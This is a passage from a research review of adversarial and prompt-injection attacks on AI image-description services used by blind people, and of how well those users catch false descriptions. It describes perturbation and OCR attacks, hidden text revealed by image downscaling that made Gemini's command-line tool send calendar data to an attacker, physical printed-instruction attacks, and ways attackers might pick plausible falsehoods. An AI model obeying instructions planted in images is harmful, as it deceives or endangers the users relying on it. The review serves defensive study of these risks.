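Only 50 of the 6,615 pairs showed any trace of the attacker's phrase. In 31 of them, the answer contained only a loose fragment of the theme, such as the word "PRESIDENT" where the attack was meant to insert the election claim. Another 17 contained a close variant of the phrase, and two contained it word for word. BLIP-2, an older design that compresses the whole picture into a small set of numbers, was unaffected and accounted for a third of the pairs. Without it, the overall rate would be 1.1%.

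Both exact matches involved the web address. In one, Liu and Lao asked Qwen2.5-VL-3B to extract all the text from the screenshot of code, but the model described a web browser and included the attacker's address. For the shipping bill, from a company called Zertron, the attacker wanted the description to contain a request for a card number. DeepSeek-VL instead described a payment receipt from "Ztehan Corporation" and mentioned an account number and bank details that were not there. These invented details would sound normal to someone who can't see the bill.

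The bill was the most susceptible of the seven pictures, with some trace of the attacker's phrase in 1.4% of pairs. Liu and Lao suggest that a false address or account number fits more easily into a description of a document than into one of a dog. But the chat screenshot was also mostly text, and it showed no trace of any phrase.

The very low rate of control is partly due to the attack method, AnyAttack, which had already done poorly on newer open models in Shahgir and colleagues' tests. Liu and Lao acknowledge that it loses much of the exact phrase. An attacker who prepared one picture for one likely question might do better. The high rate of disruption also needs caution, because the test for changed wording counts harmless rephrasing and the study didn't compare the attack with random noise of the same strength.

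Liu and Lao also uploaded their altered code screenshot to GPT-4o, which detected distortion, read the code correctly and did not produce the web address. They tried this only once and kept no transcript, and GPT-4o is now several generations old. The test is therefore weak evidence about current commercial models, but it gives no sign that this attack works on them.

### Attacks on text recognition

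Optical character recognition (OCR) software converts pictures of text into characters and is much older than vision-language models. A description service might use OCR in its document mode and a vision-language model for photographs. Outsiders can't tell, for instance, which kind of software Seeing AI uses to read a letter.

Song and Shmatikov (2018), in *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images*, attacked Tesseract, a widely used open-source OCR system, with full access to its workings. They took 120 pairs of words that look alike but have opposite meanings, such as "hire" and "fire", and slightly altered the picture of one word in each pair so that Tesseract would read the other. This worked more than 90% of the time in most of the 16 fonts they tried.

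They then altered whole documents taken from Hillary Clinton's published emails. One was an invitation to a dinner on Tuesday, May 19. Tesseract read the date as Thursday, May 21, turned a five-minute visit into a 50-minute one, and changed the sender's name from Terry to Jerry. In another document, it read a statement that the United States would increase its forces in Afghanistan as saying it would decrease them. The changes affected only the lines that contained the chosen words, and Tesseract read the rest of each page correctly.

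This kind of attack would suit someone who wanted to mislead a blind reader about a letter. A wrong date in an otherwise accurate reading gives the listener no reason for doubt, especially if the weekday matches. The attack also shows that high contrast alone can't protect print. Song and Shmatikov succeeded because they could calculate gradients through the text-recognition program itself, and they chose replacement words spelled almost the same as the originals.

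Tesseract reads each letter in context, so a change that made it read "include" as "exclude" might not make it read "internally" as "externally". Changes strong enough to survive printing usually made Tesseract reject the picture as too noisy, though the researchers did get one altered word to work after printing and scanning it.

Later studies have not shown the same control over modern text-reading models without full access to them. Nguyen Tien and Le (2025), in *Robustness Evaluation of OCR-based Visual Document Understanding under Multi-Modal Adversarial Attacks*, tested six families of models that use OCR to extract information from documents such as forms and receipts. The models did worst when the researchers altered whole lines, or changed the pixels, the recognised text and its position on the page together. But someone who only sends a picture can't directly edit the OCR output,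 and a drop in accuracy doesn't show that an attacker can make a model report a particular false text. *Counterfeit Answers* (2025) deals with models that answer questions about a page without a separate OCR step. To affect those models, a perturbation has to remain effective as the model processes the picture and text together.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*, tested the more realistic case in which the attacker sees only the finished transcript. They attacked DeepSeek-OCR, a recent vision-language model built to read documents. Their program makes random changes to a page, compares the resulting transcripts and uses the differences to estimate which changes help the attack. On some demonstration pages, the model repeated itself, stopped early or printed part of its own instructions. The researchers failed to make it write text of their choice.

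They also tried to ruin the transcripts of ordinary pages, and none of the nine completed attempts met their standard for success. That standard was very strict, requiring a new transcript with a similarity of at most 0.05 to the original on a scale from 0 to 1. On a page of 2,000 characters, one wrong digit in a dose leaves the similarity at 0.9995. The pilot therefore gives little reassurance about small errors, which a listener is least likely to notice. It does suggest an attacker who can only watch the transcripts will find it hard to choose which error appears.

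### Text that appears when the picture shrinks

A picture can also contain words that are invisible at full size and become readable when a service shrinks it. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes such attacks on several commercial products. The smaller picture does contain the words and the model reads them correctly, so the attacker doesn't need to make the encoder misread the image.

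The attack depends on how software shrinks a picture. The software calculates each new pixel from a group of old ones, giving some more weight than others. An attacker can change the pixels with the most weight and leave their neighbours nearly unchanged. The changed pixels blend in at full size but dominate the smaller version, where they form letters. Different programs shrink pictures differently, so the attacker first has to work out which method the service uses.

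Trail of Bits, a security company, showed that this worked on Google's Gemini through its website, programming interface and command-line tool. It also worked on Google's Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, another company's AI assistant. The hidden words were instructions to the model. In the most serious case, the Gemini command-line tool followed them and sent a user's calendar data to the attacker without asking for confirmation. *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems*, a 2025 Black Hat Europe talk on the same work, extends the idea to other automatic steps, such as dithering, which reduces the number of colours in a picture.

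Neither source reports a test with a false label, a false price or a description service. But a model that can read hidden instructions can presumably also read a hidden drug name, and a request to read all the text in the picture could lead it to include that name. The same ability that lets a model read printed words correctly despite small perturbations helps the attacker here.

A hidden label might not replace the true one. In the published example, the hidden words are in large dark areas of the picture, so the original print elsewhere could remain and the model might read out both. A white page with black text has few large dark areas, though other methods of shrinking the picture may allow text to be hidden elsewhere. The companies may also have changed how they process pictures since August 2025. Trail of Bits recommends showing users a preview of the picture the model receives, but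 this would not help someone who can't see it.

### Medicine, money, letters and signs

Among everyday reading tasks, the evidence of danger is strongest for reading medicine packages, because commercial models gave harmful answers about a real package in a test. The danger is greatest when someone else supplied the picture, such as an online seller's product photo, and when the user asks for a judgment instead of the words on the box. Someone who photographs a box from their own cupboard faces only the ordinary risk of hallucinations.

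The Tesseract experiments show that altering a letter or bill sent as an image file could, in principle, change one date or number in its description. No comparable result exists for the commercial models in these studies, which could still read altered print when the question directed them to it. An app that used an unmodified open-source reader would be more vulnerable. Paper letters are safer because the alterations would have to survive printing and a phone camera.

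Prices and account numbers in image files carry the same risk as other print on a bill. Banknotes are different because people normally hold the note and take the photo themselves. A false denomination would therefore probably require visible marks on the note, though none of these studies tested banknotes.

Street signs and door signs look least exposed to small pixel changes, because large print resists such changes and users take the pictures themselves. This ranking is an inference, since these studies did not test signs either. It would not hold for a screenshot of a sign that someone else posted online, because that person could have altered the pixels.

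## How would an altered image reach a blind user, and must the change be invisible?

An attacker who alters an image file must get it to a blind person with its pixels mostly intact. It is much harder to alter a physical object so that the change still works when the blind person photographs it.

### Posts, messages, shops, web pages and documents

Anyone who posts a picture on social media chooses its pixels, but the platform usually shrinks and recompresses it before others receive it. Posting there gives an attacker a large audience for a false claim. In the mushroom example from Zhang and colleagues, Grok gave its bad advice on a social network, where a reader who knew about mushrooms could have objected. A description service answers one person in private, so nobody else is likely to hear the mistake and correct it.

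An attacker can choose the victim by sending the image in a message or email. Messaging apps often compress photos, though some can also send them uncompressed as documents, and email attachments normally arrive unchanged. The sender might be a fraudster with a false invoice, or someone on a dating site who wants an app to describe a better-looking person. Either would have to know or guess that the recipient relies on AI descriptions. Acquaintances and former partners may therefore be more likely attackers than strangers, but this is a guess with no data behind it.

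In an online shop, the seller supplies the photo and the marketplace typically makes smaller copies of it. A seller can use altered photos to promote a poor product or make a rival's look worse. Zhang and colleagues assume that an auditor may inspect the photo later, so it has to look like a routine submission. An unnoticeable change also gives the seller a defense that an outright lie would not. If a blind buyer complains that an app called a $50 watch a Rolex, the seller can truthfully reply that the photo showed the $50 watch and the listing never mentioned Rolex.

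The owner of a web page controls even more, including the size and format in which visitors receive a picture, and can avoid recompression. Someone who creates a PDF has similar control over a scanned page inside it, and might want to misstate a price or a deadline. Many PDFs contain real text that a screen reader can read without an image model, so this route matters mainly for scans.

The blind person's own device may change the pixels again. Sharing a picture directly usually sends the file itself, while a screenshot redraws the picture at the size of the screen. Zhang and colleagues report that a screenshot of any altered picture in their paper is still enough to mislead a reverse image search.

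### What compression does to a perturbation

Compression is an unreliable defence. Some perturbations pass through it almost unharmed, and others mostly stop working.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy compressed 50 of their altered pictures as JPEGs at quality settings of 70, 80 and 90, where lower numbers discard more detail. Their VISTA attack succeeded against GPT-5 in 94% of attempts without compression, and in 92%, 90% and 96% at those three settings. Shrinking the pictures to 512 or 768 pixels a side made just as little difference. Blurring lowered the success rate more, and replacing pixels with the average of their neighbours cut it to 56%.

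The researchers simulated these steps, so they didn't test any social network's actual processing. But they uploaded 100 altered pictures by hand to the ordinary websites of three chatbots, and report success in 92% of cases overall. That is surprisingly high, since the same attack averaged about 79% through the three models' programming interfaces. Choosing pictures that had already worked would explain the difference.

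*Disrupting Hierarchical Reasoning* (2025) reports similar resilience for a perturbation meant to stop models from working out where a photo was taken. The perturbation lost almost none of its effect at quality 75 and little at quality 50.

Two attacks on models that operate a computer screen did much worse after compression. In *MissClick* (2026), the attacker tries to make a model click on a chosen spot. Compression at quality 75 cut the rate of such clicks to below 5%. *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (2026) describes an attack that steers which item an AI agent picks. The same compression reduced its success rate from an average of about 87% to 23%, because compression changed the pixels far more than the attack was allowed to.

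The difference may arise because a click depends on exact coordinates, which small changes in fine detail could easily alter, while a perturbation that suggests "oyster mushroom" can use coarser patterns that JPEG compression preserves. If so, attacks that make a model misdescribe a scene would survive posting better than attacks that make it produce precise false wording. No experiment has compared the two on the same model.

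Attackers can also plan for compression. JPEG rounds numbers off, which leaves the attacker's program without useful gradients for adjusting the image. In the item-picking study, the researchers replaced the rounding with a smooth approximation while searching for effective changes, and success after real compression rose from 23% to 41%. Someone attacking through a social network can more simply post the picture from a private account, download the platform's copy and try it in a description app.

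### Checking for phishing

Some blind people may use a description service to check whether a message or web page is genuine, and a scammer would want the answer to be yes. In *How people with visual impairments can stay safe from cyberthreats*, the security company Kaspersky describes testing Be My AI with a screenshot of a fake Facebook sign-in page. The app first described the page in detail. When the testers asked "Can I trust this page?", it pointed out the wrong web address and advised them to close the page. It recognised a phishing email in its first description.

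Those were ordinary scams with unaltered pictures. A scammer trying to defeat the check would control everything on the web page except the address bar, which the browser draws. Zhang and colleagues' attack on news articles failed when they altered only the photograph in a screenshot, so the model would probably still detect a strange address. The check is weakest when the user shares a picture without its surroundings. If an email consists of one large image and the user shares only that image with the app, the model doesn't receive the sender's address, and the scammer has chosen every pixel it does receive.

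The scammer could also skip the perturbation and write a false assurance into the picture. Kaspersky warns that AI models are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions planted in its input. Kaspersky didn't test this on Be My AI.

### Photographs of physical things

A perturbation on a real object has to work after being printed and then photographed. A budget of 8/255 is about 3% of the range from black to white, and a printer may not reproduce such small differences. Distance and poor focus then blend neighbouring dots, much like the averaging that weakened VISTA. Tilting the object moves the pattern, and uneven light changes its contrast.

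Researchers who attack vision-language models often leave this problem for later. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (2026) tests changes confined to small areas of a picture, mainly in digital files. It says sensor noise, lighting and camera angle may weaken them. None of the recent studies covered here tested a vision-language model on a photo of a faint printed perturbation. The nearest result is from Song and Shmatikov, who printed and scanned a single altered word that the much older Tesseract program then misread.

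The physical attacks researchers have tested are larger and easier to see. *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026) describes shining a triangular patch of light on part of a scene, and reports strong effects in digital and physical tests. It claims to present the first physical attack on vision-language models, but a study using printed words appeared three months earlier.

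In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) put printed instructions on paper bags, books, screens and posters. A small wheeled vehicle filmed them, and a model used the pictures to decide where to drive. The attackers didn't know what the user had asked for. The table gives the range of success rates across six models, including GPT-4o. All six models are now out of date.

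| Condition | Easiest | Intermediate | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 81–99% at 1 metre | 50–89% at 3 metres | 5–36% at 5 metres |
| Viewing angle | 67–99% head-on | 53–82% at 45° | 3–31% at 60° |
| Blur | 67–99% when clear | 64–82% when moderate | 25–55% when heavy |
| Light | 61–100% by day | 62–98% at dusk | 55–97% at night |

The attack mostly fails at a 60° viewing angle in Ling and colleagues' own results, although they call it highly robust to viewing angle. Darkness barely affected the attack, but distance weakened it by making the words too small to read, a problem that larger letters would fix.

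In one of their imagined scenarios, someone in a shopping centre asks an assistant "How do I get to KFC?" and a planted sign corrupts the directions. A blind person wearing smart glasses could plausibly be in that position. But the model in the experiment chose from a short list of movement commands and had been told it was a navigation agent called Nova. A description app might just read the sign aloud, which would be correct and possibly harmless.

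Misleading text can even be handwritten. *SCAM* (2025) is a collection of 1,162 photos for testing whether such text misleads AI models. Each photo shows an everyday object beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word.

### The photos that blind people take

The photos blind people take are often blurred, tilted or badly framed. Garg, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *It's trained by non-disabled people*, surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people in the United States who use AI to describe images. About two-thirds of those who answered the question said taking a good photo was the hardest part of identifying a product, and 63% of all respondents usually needed two or three photos.

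The researchers then tested four models on 1,859 product photos taken by blind people. The best, GPT-4.1, identified the product in 98% of the good photos, but only 75% of the flawed ones and 69% of those with several flaws. These figures are probably too high for everyday use, because the researchers kept only photos that most sighted captioners could describe. They also cite an earlier analysis in which only 46% of 265 photos of medicine packages were legible.

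A faint printed perturbation would probably stop working in a bad photo. The small print on a package would also become unreadable before a large false label stuck beside it did. So a crude sticker might work best in photos where the model can't read the real label. This is an inference from separate experiments, since Garg and colleagues tested no attacks.

Such a sticker would affect people who depend on the AI's answer. In the survey, 69% said they would mostly or always use only AI to read a food label, and 45% said the same of a medicine label. But the sticker would reach only people who handle that object or walk past it, and someone would have to go there to attach it. AI also makes mistakes without an attacker. In one case from the survey, it described canned pears as peaches in a household where one person was very allergic to peaches.

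### Does the change have to be invisible?

Zhang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the model gives the answer the attacker wants and an observer finds nothing wrong with the exchange. In most of their examples, the observer is a sighted person who looks at the picture and reads the answer. A blind person on her own hears only the answer, so the attack can escape her notice even if the picture looks altered, provided the description sounds plausible and fits what she already knows.

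This lets the attacker make larger changes, which work better. When VISTA was tuned to each model, doubling the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 raised its success rate from 82% to 97% on GPT-5 and from 5% to 70% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. An attacker who expects no sighted audience could go well above 16/255. The size of the change is still limited, because the model may mention the damage. GPT-4o reported distortion in the picture that Liu and Lao uploaded, and a description that begins with "a heavily distorted image" would make a listener suspicious.

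If no sighted person will ever look at the image, though, the attacker doesn't need a perturbation. They can send a blind forager an ordinary photo of oyster mushrooms and claim that it shows the ones in the basket. The model will describe the photo correctly, and the forager will be just as badly misled. Similarly, a forged letter can deceive a blind user even if the model reads it accurately. Perturbations are worth the effort mainly when the same file has to look like one thing to sighted people but be described as another by the model.

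The change must be hard to notice when sighted people will also see the image. Sighted followers would report a public post that was obviously damaged, and moderators and other customers also see shop photos. The same applies when an attacker wants to mislead only the blind members of a group, for instance by sending everyone the same notice.

A sighted companion or volunteer who hears the description while looking at the picture will notice that the two don't match, however faint the noise is. Making the change invisible helps the attacker only with people who see the picture without hearing the app's description. It gives little protection from a later investigator who has the original photo and can subtract one file from the other to see exactly what changed.

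Zhang and colleagues concede that even faint changes are sometimes visible, but argue that an attack can still be worthwhile for the attacker if it fools only some of the people who see it. Blind users would presumably be among those fooled. It is less clear whether people with low vision would be, since someone using a magnifier might notice an odd grain in the picture without knowing what it means.

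When only a blind person is likely to examine the picture, the simplest option is plainly visible text. The best evidence that such text can change a service's description comes from research intended to make descriptions more accurate.

### Alterations made for good reasons

In *Prompt injections as a tool for preserving identity in GAI image descriptions*, Glazko and Mankoff (2025) started with a photo of an autistic, non-binary colleague. Be My AI, GPT-4o and Gemini mostly described the colleague as a woman, and none mentioned autism. The researchers then used the Mac's Preview app to type small black text onto the colleague's dark jacket. One version was a long, polite request about pronouns and autism, and the other was a few short phrases, including "They/them!"

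Be My AI gendered the colleague correctly in all four tasks with either version, from a plain description to an invented dialogue. It also used the information about autism, although in the plain description it only reported the words, without describing the colleague as autistic. GPT-4o ignored the long request but responded to the short phrases.

For a blind user, the altered photo produced a more accurate description than the original. But the same few minutes of typing could add a false name or job to someone's photo, and nothing in the experiment suggests that Be My AI could distinguish a true caption from a false one. The experiment tested only one photo on a 2025 version of the app, so it doesn't provide a success rate.

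Privacy tools can cause trouble by leaving things out of a description. In *VIP*, Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025) developed a perturbation that hides one chosen part of a picture from a model. In an encoder, each small square of the picture draws information from the others, in proportions called attention weights. VIP lowers the weights for the hidden squares in the encoder's early layers, so little information about them reaches the language model. On 1,000 photographs and three older open models, it reduced detection of the hidden object by up to 98% and left the rest of the description largely the same.

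VIP needs access to the model's own encoder, and the main tests put no limit on the size of the change, so a commercial service might well still describe the hidden part. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues intend VIP for pictures that friends should be able to see but machines should not, yet a blind friend relies on a machine to describe the picture. If the tool worked on her app, she would hear a fluent description with one person or object missing and no sign of a gap. The location-hiding perturbation in *Disrupting Hierarchical Reasoning* could similarly affect someone who asks where a holiday photo was taken.

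### Recorded cases

None of these sources records a real attack on a blind person with an altered image. In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues still described such attacks on the public as a future possibility. But research papers are a poor place to look for crimes, and there could be cases in news reports or police files.

The closest real case, described by Kaspersky, involved no altered picture. In 2023, Tim Utzig, a blind student from Baltimore, lost $1,000 on X to someone who had hacked a sports journalist's account and was pretending to sell laptops for charity. The page carried a "temporarily restricted" notice, and the account's biography and list of followed accounts had changed. Utzig's screen reader announced none of these warning signs, so the scammer didn't need to fool a model.

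A blind user misled by an altered image might never find out, because the wrong description would seem like an ordinary hallucination. The evidence may also be lost, since Kaspersky reports that Be My Eyes keeps Be My AI conversations for no more than 30 days.

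## How well do blind users detect false descriptions?

Blind and low-vision people catch many of the mistakes that description services make, but they miss many others, especially plausible ones. The evidence comes from studies of ordinary model errors on unaltered pictures, not from attacks. Those studies also show how people check descriptions, so they can be used to infer which of an attacker's falsehoods would probably go unnoticed.

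The most direct measurement comes from *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* (2024), in which 12 blind and low-vision people used a camera program called URCam and tried to tell when it had misidentified an object. They changed the angle, the background and the size of the object in the picture, but found only half of the errors and did no better when they repeated the task. Garg and colleagues add that the objects were common foods such as soda, canned goods and bags of chips, and suggest that similar shapes and sizes made the errors harder to catch.

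With only 12 participants, "half" is a rough figure. They also knew they were looking for errors, while someone using an app at home usually has no reason to expect one. But people at home often know what they have bought, which should help them notice a false description.

### How much people trust the answers

People who trust a description have little reason to check it. In Garg and colleagues' survey, more than half of respondents said they rarely or never checked a product description with a sighted person.

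*How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared people's trust with the accuracy of the answers they received. The researchers built an app called VisionPal, modelled on Seeing AI and running on GPT-4o. For two weeks in late 2024, 20 people used it to take photos and hear a one-sentence description, and could then ask questions. They recorded 551 uses and completed a short questionnaire for 446 of them. The researchers checked the app's answers against the photos.

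VisionPal's opening descriptions had no false details in 92% of cases, but its follow-up answers were partly or wholly false for 22% of the 549 questions that could be answered from the photos, and for 35% of questions about text. Many of these errors were hard to notice, such as a wrong address, a wrong cooking time or a dose of 200 mg instead of 100 mg. When the text was unreadable, the model still gave confident-sounding answers.

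The researchers counted 122 answers with false information, but participants rated the app's trustworthiness at 3.76 out of 5 on average. They chose one of the two lowest ratings in only 26 of the 446 completed questionnaires, typically after they had acted on a wrong answer or a sighted person had corrected it. This suggests that many errors went unnoticed, but a detection rate can't be calculated from these figures. Participants gave one rating for each use of the app, which could include several questions, and they might have noticed a mistake but still found the rest of the conversation trustworthy.

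The same researchers had earlier tested an app that ran on an older Microsoft captioning model. Only 32% of its descriptions earned full marks for accuracy, and users rated their trust at 2.43 out of 4. The two scales differ, but users were apparently more sceptical of the worse system. Basing trust on past accuracy is sensible when errors are accidental, since a service that has usually been right will probably be right again. It does not protect users from an altered picture, because the attacker has chosen one on which the service fails.

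Concern about over-trust also predates chatbots. In 2017 research on automatic image captions, MacLeod and colleagues argued that designers should encourage mistrust because blind people could not easily detect the errors (cited in *Misfitting With AI*, Alharbi, Lor and colleagues, 2024).

VisionPal's users rated the app as trustworthy or better in more than three quarters of the uses that involved describing people and more than 87% of those that involved understanding a scene. Both uses were uncommon, so these percentages are based on few entries. Users more often gave low ratings for reading text, partly because the app sometimes summarised a label or refused to read a letter. Attacks on commercial models, however, have worked better on people and scenes than on printed text. If this pattern of trust holds more widely, users are least suspicious of the kinds of answer that attackers can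 falsify most easily.

### Mistakes that hurt people

In Hanuschock and Silverman's analysis of the American Foundation for the Blind survey, 61 of the 290 BLV users (21%) said that an AI description error had hurt them. Among sighted users the figure was 9%, whether or not they had a disability. The researchers suggest that the rate is higher for BLV users because they can't check the picture by eye and more often use AI for financial or medical information.

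BLV users could also be reporting more harm because they use AI descriptions more often. They were a little over twice as likely as sighted users to report harm, but more than five times as likely to use AI descriptions every day. The survey doesn't show that any single description is more likely to harm a blind person than a sighted one.

When asked about harm, some respondents also reported near misses, including the "chew 4 tablets" answer about a tube of medicine. Another respondent got tax information that would have caused serious filing mistakes, but checked it with a human first. But the survey couldn't count harm that people never traced to a false description. For example, someone who took the wrong dose and felt unwell might blame the illness they were treating.

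Disabled users, most of whom were BLV, reported more harm than nondisabled users but rated AI descriptions as slightly more accurate. Fifty-nine percent of disabled users called them "mostly accurate", compared with 52% of nondisabled users. Disabled users may have had better results or lower expectations, but they may also have missed more of the errors.

### Checking against what they already know

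Alharbi and colleagues interviewed 26 people in September and October 2023 about how they check AI descriptions. Twenty-five were totally blind and one had low vision. Before the interviews, the researchers asked each person for three examples of using AI, covering answers they felt sure of, unsure of and doubtful about. All 26 used Seeing AI but only seven used Be My AI, so many of the examples involve older software that made cruder mistakes.

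Participants often compared a description with what they already knew. One tried Be My AI in a familiar bar and heard it list brands that the bar didn't sell. Another used an app on a cat, and the app described it as a "rattlesnake". They also recognised typical errors. Text-reading software often reads m as "rn", so "dot com" becomes "dot corn". One person heard "Heetos" and worked out that the packet contained Cheetos.

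Such checks work best when an error doesn't fit the situation, but an attacker can choose an error that fits. At the bar, the attacker would pick a brand that the bar sells. The altered email in Song and Shmatikov's experiment gave the correct weekday for its false date. Accidental errors can be just as convincing. Seeing AI read "10/01" on one participant's paperwork as a deadline of October 1 instead of January 10, and both are plausible deadlines.

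Familiarity can also make people doubt a true description. When Be My AI described a vending machine in a school staff room, one participant found this odd because no other staff room they had known had one. A colleague confirmed that the machine was there. People who judge descriptions by what is normal can doubt true ones and accept false ones.

Garg and colleagues' survey shows that ordinary errors are often plausible too. Respondents had heard garlic powder described as turmeric, frozen shrimp as frozen chicken, and agave nectar as maple syrup. They reported partly correct descriptions like these more often than completely invented ones. Some had also heard the wrong name for a medicine. One caught the mistake because they had never owned the medicine the app named. This check would have failed if the app had named another medicine they owned.

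An attacker needs to know something about the victim to exploit this. A former partner might know which medicines someone takes or which company sends their gas bill, but a stranger who posts a picture publicly would have to guess. Attacks can also produce unwanted details, such as the Air Jordan name in Grok's answer about worn-out shoes, which would alert a blind person who knew the shoes had no brand. But an attacker who tests the pictures beforehand can discard any that produce such details.

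Prior knowledge is most useful for detecting false descriptions of people's own belongings, such as the tins in their cupboard, but these are also the hardest things for an attacker to tamper with. People often ask for a description of someone else's picture because they don't know what it shows. A blind person looking through a stranger's dating profile, for example, has almost nothing to check the description against.

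Users also can't learn from ordinary use how an app will handle an altered image. Alharbi and colleagues' participants advised beginners to learn these apps' strengths and weaknesses by trying them on familiar things, where a mistake would do no harm. This is good advice for ordinary errors, but an app that reads 50 unaltered letters well could still misread an altered one.

The habit of correcting small errors could help an attacker. A listener used to hearing "dot corn" might mistake the garbled company name in Liu and Lao's altered bill for a reading error, mentally correct it and accept the invented bank details. No study has tested this, but several participants in Alharbi and colleagues' study said they had grown used to reading between the lines.

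### Checking by touch

Blind users can often tell by touch when a description names the wrong kind of object. An app described one package as "possibly ice pop or possibly ice cream bar", but a participant in Alharbi and colleagues' study could feel corn on the cob through the cellophane. Another participant rejected the app's description of a shirt as light blue because the fabric felt like that of their lavender shirt. Hearing also helps. One participant could partly tell cans of beans, corn and tomatoes apart by shaking them.

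None of this helps with small print. A bottle of 100 mg tablets may feel exactly like a bottle of 200 mg tablets, and paper feels the same whatever date is on it. Garlic powder and turmeric may come in identical jars, though a user could tell them apart by smell. To avoid detection by touch, an attacker would change a number or product variety in the description but not the type of object. Braille on a medicine package could expose a false name, but only if the manufacturer had included it and the user could read it.

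Blind people sometimes trust a description over their own sense of touch. In *Lost in Instructions*, Padma Reddy, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 blind people about using AI and printed manuals to assemble, operate and repair household products. One was told to press a button that didn't exist. She kept running her hands over the device, convinced she had missed something. "You start doubting yourself instead of the instructions," she told the researchers.

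The researchers then watched seven other blind people work with a desk organiser, a ring light, a lamp timer and an alarm clock. The participants had roughly four times as long as sighted people had needed. They could use the manuals and AI tools, and ask the researchers for help if they got stuck, but they could not call a volunteer. None managed the tasks independently, and they completed fewer than half of the steps correctly without help.

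These results don't measure how well people detect false descriptions, because the manuals relied heavily on diagrams and much of the AI's advice was vague or incomplete rather than false. But participants could handle the product, unlike someone asking about an online picture, and touch still wasn't enough to make up for poor descriptions.

In *Not Seeing the Whole Picture*, a 2026 study of visually impaired people who built their own assistive devices, the AI assistant sometimes described features that the building kit didn't have. When a device failed, participants could not easily tell whether the assistant had invented something or they had set up the kit incorrectly.

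People who use their own photos may also blame the photo for a wrong answer. One of Alharbi and colleagues' participants wondered whether poor photography had caused some of the errors. With so many innocent explanations, someone who catches a false description of an altered picture would have little reason to suspect the sender. They might discard the description but go on trusting the sender, who could then try again.

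Touch doesn't help with most pictures that other people supply. A shopper choosing between product photos can't feel the watch until it arrives, and nobody can feel the mushrooms in a social media post. So this check fails when an attacker has the most control over the pixels. It may work better against a physical attack. Someone handling a can might feel the edge of a sticker with false text on it, although many genuine products also carry price stickers.

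Some systems let blind people explore a picture by touch. *Beyond Being Accurate* (Kim, Oskiper and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on one called ImageExplorer. In that research, exploring a picture in layers made blind participants more sceptical of AI errors than reading a caption did. Greater scepticism would also be useful against an attack, but if software generates the layers from the same altered pixels, the layers could repeat the false description.

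### Finding out by acting on the answer

Sometimes people discover an error by using the information. A participant in Alharbi and colleagues' study asked Be My AI for the extension number of their work phone, then called it to see whether the phone would ring. This quick, harmless check revealed the error when the call went to a school counsellor instead.

Other mistakes have worse consequences before users discover them this way. One of Garg and colleagues' respondents became suspicious of a medicine description only because a prescription was taking too long to finish, and then called the pharmacy. Another used the wrong variety of lotion, which left a white layer on their skin that they didn't notice until someone mentioned it.

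An attacker would prefer a falsehood whose consequences come late or can't be undone. If a user paid a bill using a false account number, the payment might go through, and they would learn of the mistake only when the real company complained. Someone who cooked a poisonous mushroom because of an altered picture would learn of the error only after eating it. A user might never discover that a description of a stranger's face was false.

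Checking a description against information that doesn't come from the picture is safer. Some of Garg and colleagues' respondents use ScriptTalk, which identifies medicines with radio tags. Altering a photo of the package would not change the data on the tag. But this works only if the medicine has a tag and the user has the package, not just a picture of it. Users can also take another photo, try a second app or ask a sighted person, though these checks have weaknesses too.

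### People with some usable sight

Most of this evidence provides little information about how much a small amount of sight helps. Alharbi and colleagues interviewed only one person with low vision. Twelve of the others could perceive light, but that is not enough to check what a picture shows. Padma Reddy and colleagues excluded anyone who could use remaining sight or a magnifier for the tasks. The VisionPal study included 13 blind people and seven with low vision, but its main figures on trust and accuracy combine the two groups. The American Foundation for the Blind's figures on harm also combine blind and low-vision people.

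A few cases from the VisionPal study suggest that people with some usable sight often can't make out fine details. One man who described himself as partially sighted got the wrong aeroplane seat number from the app, which caused confusion during boarding. Another partially sighted man asked whether there was blue mould on his cheese. The app's answer was no, but a friend nearby could see the mould.

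Both men needed a small detail. People with low vision are probably more likely to notice large falsehoods. Someone who can make out shapes on a bright, enlarged screen might notice that a supposed ambulance is a tank, the substitution that Zini and colleagues achieved with Granite-Vision, but might not be able to tell a death cap from an oyster mushroom or read a dose on a package. The type of sight loss matters too. A person who has lost central vision may see the outline of a page but not its words, while someone with a very narrow field of view may be able to read one word at a time but miss the rest.

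Low-vision users who could read print with a magnifier often use a description service to avoid that effort, so a believable answer gives them little reason to check. A description may also influence how they interpret a blurred shape they see afterwards. It is unknown whether this happens often enough to cancel out the benefit of having some sight.

People with no usable sight have the most difficulty detecting a plausible false description when the picture came from someone else. They can't compare the description with the image or touch what it shows, and they may know nothing about the subject that would contradict the description. If blind users detected only half of the errors when they could handle the objects and knew that some answers were wrong, they would probably detect fewer in this situation.

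## Does asking again, using a second app or asking a person expose the falsehood?

A blind user who doubts a description can ask the same app again, try another app, change the picture or show it to a sighted person. Only the sighted person sees what an altered picture really shows. Comparing apps still helps because they often disagree about an altered picture, but the most common answer may well be false.

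### Comparing several descriptions

Many blind people already compare apps by hand, which is slow. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, tested a prototype that does this for them. It sends a picture and a question three times to each of three models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all now out of date. The user can read all nine descriptions in a list. Another model can merge them into one text that keeps every disagreement, for instance that five descriptions mention a side table and one a nightstand. It can also briefly summarize what the models agree on, what they disagree on and what only one of them mentions.

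Fifteen blind people took part, six of whom could perceive light. Each worked through nine pictures that the researchers expected to produce differing descriptions, such as an outfit, a poor photo of medication and a map full of numbers. Participants got a single description for three of the pictures, the list for another three, and the merged text with the summary for the other three. They had up to four minutes per picture to point out anything unreliable, meaning false, speculative or a matter of opinion.

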